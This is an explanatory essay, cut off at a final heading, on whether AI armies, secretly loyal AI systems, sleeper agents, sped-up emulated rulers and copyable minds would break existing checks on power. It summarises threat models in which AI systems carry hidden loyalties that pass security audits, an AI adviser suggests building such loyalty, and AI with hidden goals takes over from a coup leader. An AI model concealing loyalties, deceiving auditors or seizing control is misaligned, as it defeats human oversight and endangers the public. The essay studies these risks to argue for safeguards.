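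The report argues that coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Joining a coup is dangerous unless enough others join too, so a plotter must persuade each recruit that they will, and anyone he approaches might report the plot. But past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when these could stop the rest of the army from intervening, so a plotter would not need to automate a whole army.

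The most direct danger is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Forethought gives three examples of how this might happen without anybody planning a coup. A company might train AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers decide further ethical limits would harm productivity. An army might hurriedly buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. Or a popular president might put AI systems throughout the government and insist that they put presidential orders first. In each case, the leader has a legitimate reason to want obedience, which makes the arrangement hard to oppose.

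After seizing power, such a leader could use machines to keep the economy running through a general strike, and to watch and censor the strikers. The leader could also replace the people who had helped with the coup. Cost might not prevent this; the report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run today and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the army or government that bought them. Suppose the head of an AI company orders obedient AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems build it into their successors, and eventually the company sells a version to the army. By then, the army's inspectors may be unable to find the loyalty, especially if the company's AI is much better than theirs.

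Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they receive a chosen signal. But Davidson and colleagues thought that such deception was still basic and easy to detect in 2025, and that hiding a sleeper agent in a prominent system took too much technical work to go unnoticed. The danger would grow once AI systems did that work, because a plotter would no longer need to trust a team of engineers.

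The remaining danger comes from a few people having capabilities nobody else has. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, and possibly as governments merge projects for security. Within a project, executives might keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Someone with sole use of them could hack an army's robots or secretly build new weapons. That person could also get excellent advice on a conventional takeover, such as which legal loopholes to use and whom to bribe.

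These dangers can make one another worse. In one of the report's scenarios, the director of a government AI project replaces its human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He initially wants to prevent harm rather than to rule. Because he worries that officials will misuse the technology, his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. These systems pass every security test because no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect their hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director sends robots to surround the White House.

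### Safeguards, and what they would cost

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups. They want outside experts to audit the systems for secret loyalties, and security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with them. They also recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one provider, make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid combining AI development in a single project unless other dangers require it.

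The authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to taking over. They place more hope in protections that nobody can remove alone. They also think leaders have a selfish reason to support such protections, because nobody can be sure who will end up controlling the machines.

Some of the safeguards conflict with other things people want from AI. An AI soldier that refuses illegal orders would provide some of the restraint that human soldiers provide now. But someone has to decide what it should do when a court and a president disagree about the law, and armies may not want to leave that decision to the AI. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping it within the law. An army of machines that judged for itself which government was legitimate could restrain a would-be dictator, but it could also make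 a terrible mistake.

Dangerous capabilities can be hard to share. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, access for defensive work. This helped them fix their systems before attackers had similar tools, which should make it harder to seize control by hacking, but it also let one company decide who could use the model for defence. Forethought had expected safety concerns to keep powerful capabilities in few hands, though a good hacking model is still a long way from a robot army that someone could steal.

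A more general objection is that the people machines would replace might not allow it. Generals can see that a robot army would make them unnecessary, and when someone proposes one, they still command human soldiers. The Ottoman sultans faced this problem with the Janissaries, an infantry corps that had grown strong enough to depose rulers. Selim III built a new army alongside them, and in 1807 they overthrew him. Mahmud II first won over the artillery and the religious scholars, then destroyed the corps in 1826 by shelling its barracks.

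The Janissaries were right that the new army threatened them, and they could stop it only while they were stronger. Generals today would also worry about foreign enemies. If a rival country automates its army, a country that refuses to do the same may lose a war. This is the main reason Davidson and colleagues expect armies to automate despite the danger.

### Earlier substitutes for public support

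Rulers have long tried to escape their dependence on the public, so a sceptic can treat AI soldiers as the latest of many substitutes for public cooperation. There is a good deal of historical evidence for this view.

Mercenaries and palace guards let rulers hold power without popular support, but made them depend on a smaller and better-armed group. In 193, Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered an emperor and auctioned his position. Egypt's sultans bought slaves, known as Mamluks, and trained them as soldiers, partly because men without local families or land would have nobody else to be loyal to. In 1250, Mamluks killed the sultan and took the throne for themselves.

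Secret police reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs by stopping opponents from organising. East Germany's government had excellent information about its opponents, but it still needed people willing to act on it. It had about 90,000 full-time secret police officers and roughly twice as many informants, in a population of about 16 million. Yet when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces did not shoot. A month later a border officer in Berlin, facing a large crowd and without clear orders, opened his gate.

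Oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers, because money from a few wells can pay for an army. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, which made his government's budget depend less on most Iranians and more on oil workers. In 1978 those workers went on strike and production collapsed. In February 1979 his army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell.

Better weapons have also reduced the number of people needed to dominate others. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost fewer than 50 of its own men. But the army still needed soldiers to fire the guns, and they could have refused.

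These cases support the sceptic as long as AI only reduces the number of people a ruler needs. A dictator who relies on ten engineers to maintain an army of drones is in much the same position as an emperor with a palace guard, because the engineers could demand a fortune or install someone else. The theory of the winning coalition still applies, and it predicts bad government for everyone outside the ten.

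The comparison fails when AI can replace the engineers too. Every earlier substitute consisted of people with families, grudges and ambitions of their own, so rulers always depended on someone, however small their coalition. Partial automation is also poor evidence about full automation, because a country that replaced nearly all its soldiers could still have a few people able to stop its ruler.

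### Chips, electricity and AI suppliers

A ruler who depends on machines also depends on the people who supply what the machines run on, and might need these suppliers as much as earlier rulers needed generals. Advanced AI runs on chips that few companies can make. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Data centres also use a great deal of electricity.

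This dependence would be weaker in one way than dependence on generals, who can stop cooperating at any moment, including when the ruler orders a massacre. If a chip manufacturer refuses the next order, the chips already in the ruler's data centres will keep working, perhaps for years. Suppliers would have to act long before a crisis, or keep some means of switching their products off, which a careful ruler would try to remove. And if robots can do all physical work, as Forethought supposes, a large country might eventually make its own chips and run its own power stations without human workers.

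Suppliers also have different interests from soldiers. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd often do so because they sympathise with the people in it or might have relatives among them. A foreign chip company mainly wants to be paid and to have its own government's permission to export. If its directors belong to the ruler's winning coalition, the ruler has to please them, but can do so without providing clean water to anyone. Dependence on suppliers would protect the public only if someone used it for that purpose, for example if several governments agreed to cut off supplies to a ruler who suspended elections.

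The company that supplies the AI would be in a stronger position than a chip manufacturer, because it might be able to make the ruler's army obey someone else. A president who replaces disloyal generals with AI may hand control of the country to the company that trained the AI. Forethought points out that a coup leader could also unknowingly use AI systems with hidden goals of their own, and stay in charge only until the systems took over. A prudent dictator would therefore have good reason to want honest audits, though the dictator would want auditors to check that the army obeys its commander, while the public would want them to check that it obeys the law.

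### How much of this is new

The answers to the four questions depend on whether a ruler needs a few people or none. Rulers have often relied on very small coalitions, so a ruler who needed only a few engineers would be an extreme case of a familiar condition, even though the cause, an army of machines, is new. A ruler who needed nobody would have no precedent.

The leaders in the Swiss experiment kept more money when they had more ways to take it, and the same familiar psychology would still affect a ruler with a machine army. If, for a few dollars, ordinary students break rules that they endorsed an hour earlier, it would be reckless to assume that a president with far greater temptations would do better. But the experiments cannot show how much worse a president would become, or whether anyone would remain decent after 20 years in power.

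A ruler's security might also benefit the public. Dictators commit many of their crimes because they fear rivals, and a ruler whom nobody can overthrow has less to fear. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* gives this as one reason for hope about secure rulers. Keltner and colleagues' theory supports the opposite prediction, because it holds that people attend to others' interests partly in response to threat. A secure ruler might stop killing rivals but also stop noticing everyone else. There is little direct evidence either way, because no experiment can give people lifelong security in power.

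Selectorate theory describes the mechanism that fails most clearly. Rulers provide for other people partly because they need their cooperation, and that incentive disappears when they need nobody. Strikes, desertion and mutiny stop working for the same reason. Any cruelty or neglect that followed would be an old failing, but these remedies for it would be gone. AI systems with secret loyalties remove another remedy. Human plots often fail because somebody talks, and a plot carried out entirely by machines may involve no person who could reveal it.

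Dividing power may still work, because several AI providers that answer to different institutions could check one another as rival officials do now. But people would have to set this up while they could still refuse to cooperate with a ruler who opposed it. After that, even waiting for the ruler to die might not help. The successors of earlier tyrants had to win support of their own, but Forethought warns that coup leaders could use AI systems to keep pursuing their goals far into the future.

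## People who think much faster than the institutions around them

Waiting for a bad ruler to die, or for the next election, works because rulers can't think or act much faster than everyone else. AI could change that in two ways. A whole brain emulation on fast hardware would think faster, so a ten-minute phone call might seem to it to last a week. Alternatively, a person thinking at normal speed could direct AI systems that act faster than anyone can review. No sped-up person has ever existed, but fast machines already trade shares and write software, so there is some evidence about them.

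An emulated person's *speed-up factor* is how many times faster they think than an ordinary human. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson used standard economics to work out how emulated people might live, and guessed that a typical one would have a speed-up factor of about 1,000.

| Calendar time | Experienced time at a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One second, the pause before someone replies | 17 minutes |
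| One day | 2.7 years |
| 14 days, the usual limit on a US federal restraining order made without hearing the other side | 38 years |
| Four years, a US president's term | 4,000 years |

### Elections, courts and old age

A person whose mind is sped up still depends on soldiers, builders and readers who work at ordinary speed. An emulated president could spend eight years of experienced time on a speech over a long weekend, but would then experience centuries of waiting for a legislature to pass a bill. The president gains time to plan, which most weakens the checks that rely on officials having too little of it.

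Elections would still remove the president on the usual date. But people vote partly on what they know of a candidate's character, and by the end of the first hundred days this president would have had 274 years to change. Courts could still forbid an action, but they work best when both sides have had similar time to prepare. Someone who gets 38 years of thinking time in two weeks has a good chance of finding a loophole. Journalists catch officials in lies partly because officials have to answer quickly, and this president would always have time to prepare an answer.

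Of the checks on a ruler's power, ageing and death would weaken most. Software does not age as a body does. Even if the law required switching off an emulated ruler after 20 calendar years, the ruler would have experienced 20,000 years by then.

All of this depends on how much faster the ruler thinks than everyone else. In Hanson's imagined society most people are fast, so emulated judges could keep up with emulated officials, although he expects bosses to run faster than their subordinates. These fast people would also have to live close together. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the world, so two equally fast people on opposite sides would experience a wait of more than two minutes for each other's replies.

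Ordinary people with one fast ruler would need another solution, such as counting terms of office in the years the ruler experiences. A four-year term would then end after a day and a half, so a cap on the speed of anyone in office seems more practical. If the cap were ordinary human speed, all the old checks would work again. But someone who doesn't answer to the ruler would have to control the hardware, which is much the same problem as controlling the ruler's army.

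### How far away brain emulation is

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, explained that engineers would have to scan a brain in great detail, turn the scan into a model and run it. They estimated that running the model in real time would take about 10¹⁸ calculations per second if each neuron could be treated as a simple unit that either fires or doesn't, and about 10²² if the model also had to reproduce the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts. Running it 1,000 times faster would take roughly 1,000 times as many calculations per second, so how fast an emulated person could think depends heavily on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows.

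*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes substantial progress since the roadmap, mostly in very small animals. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm and for adult fruit flies. For humans, they have scanned about one cubic millimetre at the necessary resolution, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of the neurons in the original release. No one has recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to see each one fire. Zanichelli and colleagues think this will probably never be possible for a human brain, so an emulation would have to infer how the cells behave from their structure, which nobody can do yet.

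Computers have already run networks the size of a human brain, but slowly. One model with 86 billion simplified neurons ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, and a model of the cerebellum alone ran 578 times slower. To run 1,000 times faster than real time, the first model would have to be at least 65,000 times faster. It also did not copy the detailed wiring of any person's brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a more biologically detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons.

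In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had gone further with a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, which produced several kinds of behaviour. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a rebuttal from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, explains that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on. Even random signals to such a body can produce what looks like a fly's behaviour.

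Sandberg and Bostrom reserved the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original because it works the same way internally. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably make up an answer about a childhood event the diary left out. An imitation of a president might likewise share the president's opinions on familiar subjects but have quite different ones about anything new.

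Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects human emulation within decades, though not within a few years. Its writer thought the idea absurd before spending a year researching it. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Nobody is close to emulating a person at normal speed, let alone 1,000 times faster.

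### Whether values would survive thousands of years of thought

Ngo thought it very likely that if his brain ran for a billion years, his values would radically shift or distort in ways he would not endorse now. A person thinking at 1,000 times normal speed would go through 4,000 years of thought in a four-year term of office, and their values could drift in that time. A billion years of thought would still take a million calendar years at that speed, so Ngo's extreme case is not made urgent by faster thinking.

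A simple calculation shows why ordinary lives may tell us little about this. Suppose a person has the same small chance *p* each year of permanently losing some important value, such as concern for strangers. The chance of still holding it after *n* years is

$$P(n) = (1-p)^n$$

If *p*, the yearly chance of losing the value, is one in 10,000, a person has a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping it for 50 years. Researchers who followed 100 such people for 50 years would probably see nobody lose it, but about a third would lose it over 4,000 years. If *p* is one in 1,000, about 95 per cent would keep the value for 50 years and only 2 per cent for 4,000.

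The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of losing the value stays constant. If that chance started at one in 1,000 but halved every century, about 87 per cent of people would keep the value however long they went on thinking. Ngo's conclusion therefore depends on whether drift slows down, and how quickly.

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Older people reported less change over the previous decade than younger people did, in both values and personality, which suggests that people settle somewhat with age. But people of every age reported more change in the past ten years than they expected in the next ten. Some may have exaggerated how much they had changed, but if they were even roughly right, rulers' sincere promises to stay the same are poor evidence that they will.

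There is less evidence about longer periods. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Mathew Harris and colleagues compared teachers' ratings of Scottish schoolchildren with ratings of the same 174 people 63 years later, and found hardly any relationship. Different people did the rating at the two ages, which may explain part of the result, and the ratings covered traits such as perseverance, not moral values. The study is one of the longest of its kind, and a person thinking 1,000 times faster than normal would experience 63 years in 23 days.

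A person sped up by a factor of 1,000 might also be very lonely, since anyone at ordinary speed would seem to take 17 minutes to begin a reply. Six men experienced something similar in the Mars-500 experiment of 2010 and 2011, when they spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow and mission controllers delayed messages to imitate the distance to Mars. Mathias Basner and colleagues (2014) reported that two of the six accounted for 85 per cent of the crew's perceived conflicts, while another two had no notable problems. The experiment is useful evidence about mood, sleep and quarrels, but six men are too few to show much about morals, and the sped-up person would live through 520 days in only twelve and a half hours of ordinary time.

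Albert Woodfox spent more than 40 years in Louisiana prisons, mostly in solitary confinement. His memoir *Solitary* (2019) describes how he held on to political and moral principles he had adopted early on. His case shows that long isolation doesn't always destroy a person's values. Memoirs are poor evidence of how often it does, because people who break down mentally rarely publish them.

No person has lived past 122. A 50-year-old who became an emulation would have 122 years of experience in less than four weeks. After that, much would depend on why older people become set in their ways. If biological ageing is the cause, an emulation that does not age might keep changing. Hanson expects emulated minds to grow less flexible simply because they accumulate experience, and to retire when younger minds outperform them. Inflexibility might protect a ruler's values, but it would make the ruler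 worse at governing an unfamiliar world.

Ngo considered giving power to a group instead. A small committee should be less erratic than one person, but larger groups run into the problems of democracy, and he doubted that any existing institution would be safe for thousands of years. Societies' values also drift. Slavery was common 4,000 years ago, and few people today wish that attitudes to it had stayed the same. But when values change over generations, people with the old values live alongside people with the new ones and can argue with them. A single fast mind could go through the same change during one term with nobody there to object.

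Of the dangers so far, drift over thousands of years of experience is the strongest candidate for a new failure. The cause would be new, and within a month conditions would be outside human experience. Existing research on habit and isolation probably applies to the first few decades of experience, but nobody knows whether the same mechanisms would still operate after a thousand years. The loss of accountability is easier to classify as ordinary politics, because officials would be evading scrutiny for the usual reasons, and a cap on their speed would restore the old remedies if anyone could enforce it.

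### Machines that act before anyone can review them

An ordinary person with fast machines would have none of these problems of age or isolation, but he would not know what he had just done.

On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators later found that the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Share prices plunged, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. Then the exchange's software stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices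 recovered within about half an hour.

The program in the Flash Crash followed its owner's instructions, which didn't include a price limit. A human broker would probably have added one without being asked once prices began to collapse. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, nearly five years after the crash, saying his fake orders had contributed to it.

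Within weeks, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. They later replaced these with limits on how far a price could move before trading stopped. US markets already had a market-wide circuit breaker, introduced in response to the crash of 1987, but the fall in 2010 was too small to trigger it. Regulators lowered its first threshold to a 7 per cent fall, and the market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020. But on 24 August 2015, the price limits paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

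Circuit breakers suit markets because a computer can monitor a price and exchanges can undo mistakes. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash. Most work has no single number that shows when something has gone wrong, so people check it by reading it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks how that kind of checking changed at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

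By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90 per cent were labelled as AI-authored. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment as before.

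The target measured only output, and human reviewers could not keep up. The company coped mostly by moving review to AI systems, and late in the period it began using AI review and automatic approval for some pull requests. If a government set similar targets for its agencies, it might take the same steps to keep up, and officials could lose track of what the agencies were doing even if no one had planned to escape oversight.

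Developers did not, however, have to reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that much of the old human review had been unnecessary, but these measures could miss security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. The researchers also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may see smaller gains. Still, the study shows that a well-funded organisation can let review fall behind within a year, even while trying to keep up.

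Academic publishing may be heading the same way. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that AI systems will eventually both write and review the papers.

Letting AI check AI solves the problem of speed, but AI reviewers may miss the same mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, while two humans did so 3.4 per cent of the time. The AI reviewers were often useful, and most of the points that only they raised were correct. But adding more AI reviewers brings in fewer new opinions than adding more people, so if one misses a mistake, the rest are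 more likely to miss it too.

### Executives have always been faster than legislatures

One objection is that governments have long had this problem and have sometimes wanted it. In *Federalist No. 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended having a single president because one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch". He thought slowness was a virtue in a legislature, where it encourages deliberation, but dangerous in an executive, particularly during a war. He also thought a single president would be easier to hold responsible, because he could not shift the blame to anyone else.

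Abraham Lincoln tested this arrangement in 1861. After the attack on Fort Sumter he called up the militia, blockaded southern ports and allowed the army to hold people without bringing them before a court. Congress did not meet until 4 July, 80 days after he summoned it, and then approved much of what he had done. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 formalised a similar sequence, in which the president acts first and Congress reviews the decision while it can still limit the damage. A president who sends forces into hostilities must notify Congress within 48 hours, and must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees to the operation.

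The usual reply is that the gap in thinking speed between leaders and institutions was never this large. Lincoln had 80 days to think before Congress met. Thinking 1,000 times faster, he would have had the equivalent of 219 years, and a longer session of Congress would not make up the difference.

The reply is weaker when only the machines are fast. A US president who learned of incoming nuclear missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch, and no legislature or court could review the order in time. People have lived with that gap for more than 60 years, but it applies to one decision, which governments have surrounded with special procedures. AI could create similar gaps in thousands of ordinary decisions, such as whom to investigate, which bank accounts to freeze and which targets to strike. Courts might still be able to review any one of these decisions afterwards,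 but they would fall behind if officials made new decisions faster than courts could hear complaints.

Fast machines therefore raise more familiar problems than fast minds do. Programs have acted faster than their owners for decades, although no government has yet handed most of its work to them. The failures still come from careless or unscrupulous instructions and from reviewers with too much to read, which existing research on organisations can help explain. In financial markets, existing remedies mostly still work, so the Flash Crash was an old failure on a larger scale. Where mistakes are permanent and no computer can detect them, review may come too late to help. A compulsory delay before acting might then help more than extra reviewers would, provided the person in charge cannot waive it by declaring an emergency.

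## People who can be copied

Much of politics assumes that there is only one of each person. An emulated person would be a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware could run as many copies as they liked. Every copy would start with the same memories, loyalties and faults, then have experiences of its own.

### Votes and rights

Suppose copied people can vote, and a candidate for governor expects to lose by 10,000 votes. The night before the election, the candidate's party makes 10,001 copies of a loyal supporter. Each copy sincerely prefers the candidate and votes once, so nobody has committed fraud in the ordinary sense. The other party can do the same, and the side that can afford more computers wins.

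A society cannot give every digital mind an equal vote and also let people make as many as they please, so it would have to restrict either copying or voting. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss this problem in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022).

Limiting copying by law and making all copies share the original's single vote are both awkward. If someone breaks the limit, the illegal copy is still a person who did nothing wrong. If copies share one vote, nobody gains votes by making more of them, but a copy who has lived separately for 20 years would still have only a fraction of a vote. New copies could instead have to wait before voting, as children and immigrants do. An 18-year wait would stop people from creating large numbers of voters just before an election. It would have to be 18 calendar years, because someone thinking 1,000 times faster than normal would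 experience 18 years in less than a week.

Other rights raise similar difficulties. A government that pays every resident a basic income would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one person get a thousand payments. If a murderer made a copy before the police arrived, the original and the copy would both remember planning the crime, and a court would have to decide whether to imprison one or both.

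People manufactured voters long before AI. Owning land in England carried a vote, so landowners used to divide their land among dependants before an election, until Parliament banned the practice in the 1690s. Queen Anne created 12 new peers around New Year 1712 to get a majority in the House of Lords for peace with France. Giving every adult one vote, whatever they own, later removed much of the opportunity, since no party can produce new adults in time for an election. Copying people would make that possible, so an old problem would return and this remedy would no longer work. The older remedy of controlling who may create voters could still work, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever issued the permits.

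### A government staffed by one person

A ruler could also use copies as officials. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members would each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. To build one, an organisation would first put a candidate through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect its software directly. It would save the version that passed and run as many copies as it needed. It would delete each copy after a short period of work, before experience could change the copy's values, and start a fresh one from the saved version.

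Shulman thought some people would accept being deleted. On one philosophical view, what matters in survival is that someone psychologically continuous with you lives on, even in a different body. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death, especially if another copy could take up their plans.

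Competition could make such people common. An employer could save a copy of a worker at their most alert and use it for every short task. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Groups that tolerated this would produce more, and in an unregulated market they could bid up the price of hardware until other emulations could no longer afford to run.

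Superorganisms would also be dangerous enemies. Shulman imagined a country that could destroy a rival with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own people to retaliation. Individuals who cared about their own lives would be horrified, but a superorganism could regard the losses as routine because it could replace everyone once it had rebuilt the hardware.

Shulman also saw possible benefits. Copies of a trustworthy person could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a tyranny. Two countries that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams to enforce a treaty, then restore the inspectors to versions saved before the inspection so that they took no military secrets home.

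Copies would appeal to a dictator because his winning coalition could consist of a single personality. Palace guards have often overthrown rulers, but usually after some of them persuaded or bribed the others. Newly made copies of the same file would have no rival factions, but they would share any weakness. A ruler with 10,000 ordinary guards can expect a few traitors and survive them. If the guards were all copies, there might be no traitors for years, but an order that disgusted one of them might then turn all 10,000 against him at once.

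### The case against superorganisms

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values on a large scale is hard. Firms and families manage it better than nations, and evolution has not produced minds that are perfectly loyal to very large groups. Copies who do different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An organisation could avoid this divergence by always returning to a single saved version, but that version would be worse at each job than a specialist, and the organisation would innovate less.

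Hanson also thought ordinary contracts could provide most of the gains. Before being copied, a person could agree on each copy's starting resources and agree that a copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. A society would need property rights anyway to stop unrelated emulations from stealing from or enslaving one another, and extending these rights to copies of the same person would cost little.

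*The Age of Em* gives a more modest picture. Most emulated workers would be copies of perhaps a thousand or fewer exceptionally productive people, and the copies of each person would form a clan. Clans would advise their members, lend them money and protect the clan's reputation. Members would still have separate jobs and interests, and would often work in teams with people from other clans, much as relatives do now.

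Hanson's objections apply more strongly to an economy than to a secret police force. A technology company that stopped innovating would go bankrupt, but a dictator may be happy with unimaginative guards. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin made his army much less competent by removing thousands of officers, because he cared more about loyalty.

A ruler who used copies of himself would have a different problem, because they would all remember being in charge and at most one could remain so. Shulman pointed out that someone about to be copied would want the copies to care about one another, and might train them to. But if the original is ruthless enough to have seized a country, the copies will be ruthless too. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his 19 brothers killed because any of them could have claimed the throne, and a copy would have a better claim than a brother.

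### What identical twins show

Identical twins are the closest thing to copied people that we can study. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously than the fraternal twins.

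That fits the idea that copies would work well together, but results from other studies are mixed. In *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018), researchers watched 139 identical and 302 fraternal pairs of six-year-olds work for themselves and then for their twin. Identical twins worked no harder for each other than fraternal twins did. In Tornero's (2017) study of 1,443 twins, identical twins were more willing than fraternal twins to sacrifice themselves for each other, but no more willing to fight on each other's behalf.

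Even a consistent result would reveal little about copies. No experiment tests whether a twin would accept deletion, and identical twins may cooperate because they are closer friends or because they expect to keep seeing each other for the rest of their lives. Twins also have separate memories from the beginning, whereas a copy would remember the original's whole past, including every promise the original privately meant to break, which might make copies trust each other less.

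From July 2006 to November 2007, Poland's president and prime minister were the identical twins Lech and Jarosław Kaczyński. They cooperated closely, so neither office did much to restrain the other, and Jarosław stayed in power until voters removed him. One pair of politicians proves nothing about twins in general, but it illustrates the danger that dividing power between two offices may not limit it when the people who hold them think alike.

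It is harder to predict whether copies would stay loyal to one another for years than anything else in this subject. If they became rivals, historians of royal families could explain much of what followed. If millions of them were willing to die for one another, the mechanism might be new. Armies and religious orders have only partly produced that kind of devotion, and their members never started with the same mind.

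### A hundred advisers with one opinion

A ruler surrounded by copies would also lose much of the benefit of asking for advice. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a majority can be wiser than its members. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between a right answer and a wrong one. If each has a probability *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

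$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The chance that a majority is right is the sum of the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right. For 101 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, it is about 98 per cent. But 101 identical copies who see the same evidence will all vote the same way, so their majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy.

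Most groups of advisers fall somewhere in between. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate the size of an enemy army, with equally large errors on average, and *r* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors. Averaging their estimates is as useful as averaging those of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent advisers. For 100 advisers with a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 divided by 50.5, or 1.98.

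| Correlation between any two advisers | Independent opinions that 100 advisers are worth | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula applies to averages, and predicting a majority vote requires knowing more about when the advisers go wrong together. But it does show why adding advisers helps so little once they think alike. If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million opinions is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

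Copies could reduce the correlation by looking at different evidence. A hundred copies of a good analyst could read a hundred archives, and they would make the same mistakes only where the analyst's judgement was at fault. Copying an exceptional adviser may also be better than assembling a mediocre committee, since one person who is right 99 per cent of the time is more reliable than Condorcet's 101 voters. Copies are much less useful for a second opinion. A defendant who appealed from one copy of a judge to another would probably meet the same reasoning and the same prejudices.

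Powerful people already suffer from advisers who all make the same mistakes. In the spring of 1941 Stalin received many warnings that Germany was about to invade, but his officials knew he didn't believe it, and his head of military intelligence presented many of the warnings as disinformation. Fear made the officials' judgements agree, and using many copies of one AI adviser would have the same effect on a larger scale. The usual remedy, consulting people who have different backgrounds and no reason to be afraid, would still work. But a ruler would have to want it, and he might not if a hundred copies had reassured him by seeming to confirm his view independently.

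### Restarting a trusted mind every month

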